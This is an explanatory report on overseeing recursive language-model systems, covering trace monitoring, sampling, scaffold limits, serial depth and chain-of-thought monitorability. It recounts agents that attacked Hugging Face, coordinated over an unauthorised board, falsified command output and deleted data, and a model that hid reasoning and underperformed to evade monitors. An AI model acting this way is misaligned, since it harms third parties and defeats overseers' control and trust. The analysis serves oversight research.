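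Training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. If an argument splits into $q$ necessary subclaims at each of $d$ levels, then $\rho = q$, and $\rho^d$ is the number of claims at the bottom of the tree. For a question like "does none of the 300 contracts allow it?", the protocol is then no better than picking a path at random.

Bob may also need far more computation than Alice. The theorem's bound on his size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims per round and about $10^{18}$ for twenty. This is an upper bound, and a trained model might need much less. But the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him with a procedure that nobody can run because each step requires the true answers. The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions, so it cannot certify the answer about one contract. It assumes that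 the person's final verdict is correct.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and three researchers who found and fixed the problem are now among the authors. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work. According to its title, a separate research update from the same month found "Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking" from reinforcement learning on debate games. This suggests that debate can train models both to answer better and to exploit the judge, but it is not evidence about this protocol in particular.

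### Judgements that resist division

All these methods depend on being able to divide the judgement into parts. One of the reviews in Ought's experiment has a paragraph about the daily indignities that a woman called Ruth suffers. A reader can learn little about the film's quality from any single sentence, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. Wu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with novels, where love or resentment can grow through dozens of details, each too small to include in a chapter summary.

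Expertise poses a harder version of the problem. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach to a new problem will get messy. She can be justified in trusting that sense but may have no argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time.

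Ought's answer was to build larger trees, with room to discuss tone and context. This could help with Ruth, where the evidence fits in one paragraph and a judge only needs to see more of it. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to split a task instead of following a fixed program, but they doubt this would solve cases involving many small details.

Another reply is that only the evaluation has to be split into parts. A person who can't break down the writing of a good contract may still be able to break down the job of judging whether a finished contract is good. Recursive reward modelling depends on this. Splitting the evaluation works well for the festival question, where one article was enough to check the winner's name, but not for a claim that no other contract qualifies.

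For knowledge learned from examples, such as the physicist's intuition, the usual reply is that people could give a model the underlying data and let it learn the pattern directly, instead of asking the tree to reproduce that knowledge. They would then have to trust what the model learned. Barnes and Christiano say that the question of whether they can calls for machine-learning experiments or theory more than for further trials with people.

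Longer context windows let a current model read all of *Pride and Prejudice* in one call, so it doesn't have to guess what "her hand" refers to. But splitting the book, which caused the marriage error, also made the work easier to supervise. A model that summarises a book in one call leaves no intermediate summaries to check, and a person still needs more than 12 hours to read a typical book from the study.

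### When the model chooses the split

An RLM produces the same kind of tree as these proposals, but nothing in its design gives a person a part in it.

| Method | Who splits the task | What a person judges |
|---|---|---|
| HCH | Imitations of a person | Nothing from outside, since every step is what that person would do |
| Iterated amplification | A person with a model's help | The model's answers to sub-questions, while composing an answer for the next model to imitate |
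| Recursive reward modelling | Varies | A new agent's work, with help from earlier agents |
| Book summaries | A fixed program | A sample of summaries, each against its direct input |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover | One small claim at the end of each debate |
| RLM | The root model | Nothing, unless someone adds a check |

In the book project, people could inspect the splitting rule once and know how the program would cut every book, but the root of an RLM writes a new rule for each run. Wu and colleagues had sketched such a system, in which a model decides whether to answer a task directly or ask for a subtask first, and asked whether a model could learn to do this on hard real-world tasks. The RLM results are partial evidence that a model can, but they provide little evidence about whether it chooses splits that people can check.

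Training also differs. Wu and colleagues used a model of the judges' preferences to reward each summary by itself, so a passage summary earned nothing for making the final summary more impressive. Harvey's reinforcement learning scored the finished report on each data room. A root trained this way can learn to divide the work in any way that leads to good reports, including ways that no lawyer could follow.

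An RLM can also produce an obfuscated argument without anyone trying to deceive. If the root prompts each leaf to check whether a contract is still in force as written, but leaves out the amendments, every reply can be consistent with its prompt. A reader who checks the calls one by one may find nothing wrong.

Adding human judges to every step would defeat the purpose of the system. With four judges per step, the minimum in Ought's experiment, the 60 hours of reading for the contracts would become 240. The earlier proposals avoid this by putting most of the human work into training, where people judge a sample of steps. The trained model then handles new tasks without them. An RLM's developers could do the same by having lawyers rate a sample of splits and leaf answers from training runs, and basing the model's reward on those ratings as well as on the final answer.

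For a single run, a lawyer can read the root's code and check whether each sub-question was sent with enough text to answer it. That would catch the missing amendments before she opened any contract. When she checks a leaf, she should be able to search the whole collection, not just the leaf's prompt.

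## How can a run be monitored when nobody can read all of it?

A lawyer who reads the root's code can tell which contracts its loop covers, but not whether 300 leaves read them correctly. Reading everything in the depth-2 run would take her 60 hours, so someone has to decide which parts of the trace to check and whether a person, a program or another model should check them.

### One call, one branch or the whole tree

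A monitor can look at one call, at a branch (a call and everything below it), or at the whole tree. In the contract run, these choices compare as follows.

| What the monitor reads | Approximate length | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf: a contract, the question and the reply | 4,000 tokens | A misread clause | An amendment that the leaf never received |
| One branch: ten contracts, the batch call's code and its replies | 40,000 tokens | A reply that the batch call dropped | A contract that the root never sent to any batch |
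| The whole tree in full | More than 1.2 million tokens | In principle, any error the trace contains | Details lost to context rot, if one model can read it at all |
| The whole tree in short: the root's code and 300 returned answers | 15,000 tokens plus code | Gaps in coverage and failed batches | A misread clause behind a plausible reply |

Monitoring every leaf means that a second model reads all 1.2 million tokens again, which roughly doubles the computing power needed for reading. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless calls, it will flag about three in a harmless run of 331 calls, and 96 percent of such runs will have at least one false alarm. A company could not halt the run at every flag. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in August 2026 that the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems.

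Checks on single calls have a more basic limit, because steps that each look harmless can add up to harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that could work by itself for hours, days or even weeks. The usual controls judged one action at a time and allowed it, blocked it or asked the user, so they did not show what a sequence of actions was leading to. After the model did things its users had not wanted, OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

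OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, and says that a replayed run does not always misbehave in the same way. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but the model was only in limited internal use during that time.

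A recursive run spreads its sequence of actions over many contexts. If each of the 331 calls had its own monitor, no monitor would read the full sequence. To follow the whole run, a monitor needs the calls in order, with their parent links and any changes they made to shared files.

Instructions can also get lost during a run. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and trained the new model to do better. A leaf starts with a fresh context, so it has less to retain, but that context includes a restriction only if the parent passed it on.

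### Choosing which leaves to read

Suppose that three of the 300 leaf answers are wrong and the lawyer reads 30 contracts at random, which takes six hours. Her chance of finding at least one of the errors is

$$1 - \frac{270 \times 269 \times 268}{300 \times 299 \times 298} \approx 0.27.$$

The fraction is the chance that all three errors are among the 270 contracts she doesn't read. She would have to read 189 contracts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, and 295 to have the same chance of finding all three.

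A sample with no errors is also weak evidence that the list is right. If 27 of the 300 answers were wrong, she would still find no errors in about 5% of random samples of 30. Random reading works much better for common failures. If 60 answers were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain about six of them, and almost certainly at least one.

The lawyer can do better by reading the riskiest answers first. For example, a program could pick out contracts where the leaf returned "no" but the text contains "with immediate effect". If each wrong answer independently has a 60 percent chance of being ranked in the top 30, reading those 30 finds at least one of the three errors 94 percent of the time. If the chance is only 10 percent, the ranking is no better than random choice. She can't know which figure applies without also reading some contracts ranked low.

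The company can also run every leaf twice, which adds 300 calls, and have the lawyer read only the contracts where the answers differ. If each leaf errs 1 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the two runs will differ on about six contracts, and those will include nearly every error. She can read them in 72 minutes.

Comparing two runs doesn't catch contracts that the model misreads every time. If each of the three errors is equally likely to be random or repeated in every run, the comparison exposes at least one of them 88 percent of the time but all three only 12.5 percent of the time. A reviewer with six hours could sensibly read every contract on which the runs disagree, then use the remaining time to read randomly chosen contracts on which they agree.

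### How well do models read traces?

The obvious way to cover more of the trace is to have a model read it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that repaired software or operated a computer. Human annotators had marked the first mistake in each failed run. Runs averaged about 30 steps and could reach 200.

Six large models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to find the same mistakes. The best result was 26.8 percent on the software runs and 32.3 percent on the computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either flagged too many correct runs or missed too many failures. Ambiguous labels probably don't explain much of this, because two annotators working independently agreed well on which step was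 the first mistake (kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

The first mistake in a run matters because errors persist. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5 percent of runs and never noticed it in 38.5 percent. Some runs did damage and still passed, so a monitor that checked only the result would have approved them. In one such run, the agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and finished its task.

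Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, on the human labels. It located mistakes better than the six large models, and the skill transferred to scientific data analysis, which was not in its training. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at a task, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on a set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on software repair. A company could use such a model to choose between several runs of the same branch. The runs in the study were single sequences of steps, so the results don't show how well Scout would follow an error through a tree of calls.

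Software can also make a trace easier to read by condensing it. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) built a program that reads a log as an agent writes it and maintains a short page with the goal, the files touched, the running totals and the calls still pending. They asked two models questions about 12 real sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 from the raw log and 0.87 from the page, which took about a fourteenth as many tokens to read. The smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 from the page, well above Sonnet's score from the raw log.

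The comparison favours the page because Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions around its fields and limited readers of the raw log to the last 100,000 characters. They note that a program could answer the same questions almost perfectly without a model, and they treat the token savings as the result that should carry over. An early version of the page also labelled a list as complete after the software had dropped some entries. On a page about the contract run, that mistake could hide the ten contracts that a loop never reached.

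To find out that a leaf misread clause 14, a reader has to go back to the text, because a page of totals can't show the error. A recursive system can do this selectively. It stores the trace in a variable, the root's code checks which contracts the run covered, and sub-calls compare each leaf's reply with its prompt. *Recursa* (2026) uses part of this approach. It keeps an agent's full history in a log outside the context window, and a second agent writes code to fetch only the records it needs to diagnose a failure.

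Selective reading can work better than reading everything in order. *MemTrace* (2026) looks for the source of errors in systems that give language models a long-term memory, and represents their operations as a graph. The paper also tested having a model read the log in chunks and update its notes after each one, but left this method out of its comparison because it was too slow and inaccurate.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

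In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research learned over six days at OpenAI.

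The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, often through recursive trees of sub-agents. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

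Random sampling was most useful for finding out what was missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages and tried to trace each to its writer. Of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected by searching for use of the message board.

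With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely agent or script. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset account for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, though 99 out of 100 alone is consistent with a true share from about 94.5 to nearly 100 percent. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR estimates that it could read a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

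GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to alter the record. It rated each example from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated examples, along with a random selection in case the ratings missed something important. The investigators still ran out of time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches.

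A record of which call started which would have shown almost none of this collaboration, because the agents were separate runs that sent messages to one another. Some agents gave others assignments, which the recipients often divided and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent, although that agent had not started any of their runs. The investigators recovered these connections by having GPT-5.6 Sol pick out important messages that each agent had written or read, then matching the writers with the readers.

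They also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts didn't record this. They used moments when an agent had checked the clock and estimated the times in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. If the sub-calls in a call tree could exchange text through a shared file, the tree's log would also need a time for each action.

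The investigators established the attack's approximate scale and its main motive, which was to learn how the test was scored. They could determine less about whether the transcripts were reliable. In a summary of the report, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) counts more than 96 transcripts in which agents deliberately falsified a command's output. All the cases the team found were small, obvious experiments. METR saw no agent succeed in altering a transcript after the fact, but could not rule it out. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what happened after July 13. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into causes as well as behaviour could take weeks or months.

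### Who checks the reader?

METR's analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent wrote a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

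The second opinion came from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also carried out about 5 percent of the activity under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. A third reader of the same kind would have added little because it would probably have shared the same bias.

A chain of readers has to end in something that a person or a simple program can verify, which is possible when a claim is easier to check than to find. If a reader reports that a leaf misread clause 14 of contract 217, the lawyer can check by reading one clause. But to check a report that a batch contains no errors, she has to redo the reader's work and read all ten contracts. A reader should therefore return the exact passage and call behind each problem it reports. People can then verify those reports quickly and use their random sample to check the parts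 the reader passed as clean.

Planting errors in a copy of the trace can also show how many a reader misses. If someone changes 20 correct leaf replies to wrong ones and the reader finds 15, its detection rate for such errors is about 75 percent. Natural errors may be harder to find, since they come from clauses that already misled a model.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* bases a plan to train a model that investigates other models on the same difference between finding and checking. To test whether a model treats users differently once it learns who they are, for example, the investigating model would propose a kind of question, a difference to look for, and a program that sends the tested model the same questions with and without the user's email address. Finding the right kind of question may take a long search, but a person can run the program in one go. However, the example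 programs use another language model to judge the replies, so somebody still has to check its judgments. Transluce presents no results yet.

Some checks don't need a model. Cui and colleagues, who trained models to mark each new working answer, tested this in a game where the player must avoid forbidden squares. Language model monitors struggled to recognise unsafe moves, but a rule-based program that read each marked move was nearly perfect, and with its help the player's success rate rose from 46 to 96 percent. Cui and colleagues built the program's rules from training runs of that one game. No comparable rule can decide what clause 14 means, but a rule that a person can read in a minute can check whether every contract number appears in exactly one leaf's prompt.

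### Limits, permissions and stopping

The scaffold can enforce limits on a run even when no monitor understands what the run is doing, because every sub-call goes through the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of turns at every level of recursion, but this doesn't cap the number of sub-calls, since one turn can start any number of them.

A limit on how many calls each call can start also allows more calls in total than it seems to. If every call may start at most 30 others and the maximum depth is 3, the tree can grow to 1 + 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,931 calls. A company that wants at most 500 calls needs one counter for the whole tree.

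Spending also needs a shared counter, but parallel calls can exceed the limit if the scaffold checks only what the run has already spent. Suppose the limit is $5, each leaf call costs two cents, and the root starts 300 of them at once. Every call passes the check because none has been charged yet, and the run spends $6. The scaffold can prevent this by reserving each call's maximum cost before starting it.

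When a limit blocks a call, the scaffold should explicitly report this to the parent. Otherwise, a run that stopped because it ran out of money could return a partial list that looks complete.

Permissions determine how much harm a call can do within its budget. An ordinary leaf can only return text, but 31 calls in the depth-2 contract run can execute code. None of them needs internet access or the ability to change the original contracts.

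A child should never have more permissions than its parent, and usually it needs fewer. In one of the minor incidents that OpenAI's safeguards missed in the replays, a model started a nested coding session with looser permissions than the task required. In another, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it ran.

Stopping the root does not necessarily stop the sub-calls it started, which can continue to spend money and change files. There is little to cancel when sub-calls run one after another, but if they run in parallel, hundreds may be in progress when someone presses stop. The scaffold has to refuse new calls, cancel those in progress, end any programs they left running, and save the partial results so that someone can investigate what happened.

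By tracing messages, METR found that one agent's background script posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. METR thinks the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but the script may have kept running after the agent stopped.

In the run where Qwen3-Coder made 382 sub-calls in a single step, a monitor that checked only between the root's turns could not have intervened until all of them had finished. To intervene sooner, it would have to check each sub-call as the scaffold starts it, which slows the run if every call waits for approval. A compromise is to require approval only for calls that can change something, not for those that only read text.

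Zhang and colleagues did not test any of these arrangements, and they call guardrails for RLMs underexplored. They expect that parallel sub-calls and isolated programming sessions could make runs much faster and cheaper, but warn that both would add complexity.

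## Is recursion in text easier to oversee than loops inside the network?

A scaffold can log, limit or block each sub-call. A looped network also repeats work, but it does so between one token and the next, where the scaffold can't observe or intervene.

A network with four layers might run its two middle layers three times. Each token then goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which makes eight layers of processing before the network writes anything. Each round passes a long list of numbers to the next. The software running the network could save those numbers, but a lawyer could not read them. In the contract run, by contrast, the root has to send its question about contract 217 to a leaf as a prompt, and the reply comes back as text in a variable.

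### Counting steps instead of loops

An ordinary network with eight different layers also does eight layers of processing before each token, and it produces no more text to read than the looped one. The useful quantity for oversight is therefore serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable outputs. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified it in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, building on Korbak and colleagues' argument that a transformer has to write down long reasoning.

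They treat the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Operations that can happen side by side count once, and operations that need each other's results add up. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps, for example, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. If $u$ is any readable output and $f^u$ is the function that computes it from earlier readable text, then

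$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \, \mathrm{Depth}(f^u),$$

where Depth is the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Someone has to decide what counts as readable. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* counts text from a model that first learned to imitate human writing, as long as later changes to the design do not add new symbols or turn the text into a code for something else. It estimates the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

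$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number of values in the network's internal state for each token, and $S$ the length of the text. The table applies this to a network with $d$ = 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, which gives 82 steps per layer.

| System | Serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 60 layers | 4,920 |
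| The same network, with all its layers run twice per token | 9,840 |
| Ordinary network, 120 layers | 9,840 |
| The 60-layer network, reasoning for 1,000 steps without text | 4,920,000 |
| The 331-call contract run on the 60-layer network, with all reasoning and messages in text | 4,920 |

Running the network twice adds as much depth as doubling its layers, so an overseer learns very little from the word "recurrence". In the contract run, every call ends its hidden computation by writing text, so the run has the same depth as a single pass through the network.

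The measure has flaws. Redwood Research found that most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from repeatedly rescaling 16 numbers, which could not hide a plan. The measure also counts a chain of thought as readable even if training has made it gibberish, so that developers can calculate a model's depth before they train it.

### What is known about Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (September 2, 2026) discussed a "looping reasoning architecture" in OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design.

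According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), Pachocki also wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". The 2026 post's guess is that this means three or four loops.

A factor of two is a large increase, because Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has grown so slowly that doubling it would normally take years. Redwood also thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor.

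When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it reported that the model's chain of thought had become substantially less monitorable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed for the longer chains. The gap remained in two test settings, where a change OpenAI made to the task shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change.

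Astra can also do much more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured, in units of time, the difficulty of the maths problems each model could solve without a chain of thought. Astra scored 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6 minutes.

None of this shows that looping caused the decline. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra can control the wording of its chain of thought better than earlier models, but that statement does not cover the shorter chains or the maths result. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on reading chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more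 capable without written reasoning. He does not list looping, although it could contribute to the third reason. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

A rough calculation shows why outsiders cannot settle this. The post on Astra's architecture cites an estimate, made with limited confidence, that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without a chain of thought. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings, which would take $1.3^{3.1} \approx 2.3$ times as many layers. That falls within Redwood Research's range for Astra, so depth alone could in principle explain the jump. But repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and better training could produce the same jump with no extra depth.

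### Is a limit on depth reassuring?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that Pachocki's figure could describe an adjustable setting that OpenAI has kept low for now. A developer can't easily add layers to a finished network, but may be able to run a looped one for more rounds with little or no retraining. He also worries that loops will make it natural to build much deeper models next time.

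The reply is that more loops may not be worthwhile. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of published looped models in which the larger ones use fewer loops. A 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 uses an average of 32, while a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 uses two. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote that survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the pattern holds for a model of Astra's size. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, the machine-learning writer Raschka adds that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps.

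Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as an oversight method, doubts that a depth limit in the hundreds is worth much. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low. The worry is more concrete in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents falsified the output of their own commands. Greenblatt argues that agents able to reason at length without text could have built an elaborate false account of what was happening, with no sign of the plan in their chains of thought. By one informal estimate in the post, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on a sabotage test. If that is right, a factor of two matters but would not make oversight collapse.

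Another objection concerns what Pachocki measured. While a transformer writes, it stores values for every earlier token, and each layer reads only the values it stored itself. Information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down. Baert points out in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that a looped network can break this rule to save memory. Suppose it runs ten rounds but has storage for only five. Round 6 overwrites what round 1 stored, and the next token's round 1 then reads the result of the previous token's round 6. Repeated over thousands of tokens, this lets hidden reasoning continue for as long as the text does, even if the words are filler.

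Pachocki's figure rules this out if it covers a whole run, but not if it covers only one token. Baert also gave OpenAI's models long chains of arithmetic with written reasoning turned off, and Astra managed chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra had statistical shortcuts for some of them, and on new versions without those shortcuts, its lead over all the other models was roughly threefold. The test shows that Astra is unusually good at arithmetic without written reasoning, but it doesn't show how Astra's memory works. A reader replied that OpenAI's statements would be close to lies if Astra shared memory in this way.

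### Reasoning and messages without words

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra still writes a token after a few loops. Some research designs don't have to. Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta, feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next input, so the model can reason for many steps without choosing a word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Coconut's depth grows in proportion to the number of these steps, unless someone finds a way to read the states.

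Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead looped part of the network before each token. The Information compared this approach with Astra's. Their model used 64 rounds effectively, although it rarely ran that many in training. That result is the main reason to take Greenblatt's dial seriously. Later designs mix the two forms. For example, Redwood Research describes a 2026 "full-bandwidth transformer" that writes ordinary text but also passes internal states from token to token. Its chain of thought could look normal while much of the reasoning happened through those internal states.

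Researchers may learn to read some of these states. Google DeepMind has argued that it can often interpret the internal states of DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole passage of text at once. Redwood Research considers such work worthwhile but expects it to become less effective as models grow, and doubts that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought.

Models could also send internal states to one another. If the calls in the depth-2 contract run did this, a message could go from the root through a batch call to a leaf and back, which is at least five passes through the network. With the 60-layer network, that is 5 × 4,920 = 24,600 steps with no text to read, and the chain gets longer if the root carries the result into its next call. A persistent memory made of internal states would be worse, because each new run could build on hidden work from all the earlier ones, so depth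 would have no fixed limit.

These results show only what a design permits. Agents might not use such a channel to plan anything, and it might not even make them better at their work. Measuring depth also misses part of the danger. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research notes that agents could exchange a great deal while adding little depth by sharing parts of their stored values, the same kind of memory that Baert discusses. It therefore suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models connected through their internal states. It expects that once a company has deeply looped models, connecting them this way could be easy.

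### What companies would report

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks AI companies to disclose three kinds of information.

Companies would regularly publish the rough distribution of serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would cover internal prototypes, because a design is easier to abandon early. Ideally, companies would give the largest depth among models with more than trivial use, and the depth of some widely used ones. They would also say whether their agents exchange internal states or use them to store shared memories. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, but might not need to see the designs. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false claims could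 be enough.

Companies would also publish their evidence on monitorability, and independent experts would review the unredacted results and run their own tests, for example every six months. In some of these tests, researchers would train a model to carry out a task without revealing it in its chain of thought. Only instructing the model to hide the task is a weaker test, because the model might deliberately perform badly.

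Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which designs it considers risky, what evidence it would need to approve them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Such a report would have answered some of the questions about Astra. Redwood Research suggests stating depth as a multiple of an open model's and publishing the method, so readers would know whether the figure covered one token or a whole run. But a report on the depth a model uses today would not reveal Greenblatt's dial unless it also gave the depth the model could reach with little extra training. The proposal is voluntary, and companies would have to disclose some trade secrets. Developers already face some pressure in Europe to report this kind of information. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report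 on monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office.

### How much protection does text give?

An overseer can read the messages that calls pass as text, but each sub-call is itself a network with thousands of steps of hidden computation. Splitting a task can also reduce how much reasoning appears in writing, because it turns a long problem into short ones that a model may not need to write out. A person needs about 12 minutes to read one of the 4,000-token contracts, while Astra's horizon without a chain of thought is 30.9 minutes. That horizon is for maths, and contracts may be harder or easier, but a leaf built on such a model could plausibly judge contract 217 without writing any reasoning.

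The text that does appear can also mislead. Besides the drift that training can cause, Astra can now write unrelated text in its chain of thought when asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and tells the model to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still answers correctly.

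On harder problems, written reasoning still seems to be necessary. While Astra worked on a programming task, OpenAI had it secretly solve maths problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra then wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught all of them.

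This favours recursion in text, because a call tree records the actions (the code, prompts and replies). The advantage is smaller when a wrong action looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a leaf call deliberately answered "no" about contract 217, the log would look the same as if it had misread the contract. The lawyer can still open the contract and check the answer, regardless of the network's depth.

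A system can also combine both kinds of recursion. If the reports about Astra's design are right, an RLM that uses Astra as its root already does. Its log has the same fields as one from an RLM with an ordinary model as its root. The log doesn't show how many rounds the network ran before each token, so that information has to come from the developer.

The scaffold can at least keep calls from passing hidden reasoning to each other. A programming session can store lists of numbers as well as text, so if a sub-call returned its internal state, the log could record the whole message without anyone being able to understand it. The owner of an RLM can prevent this by having the scaffold accept only text from sub-calls and having people regularly check that they can still follow that text.
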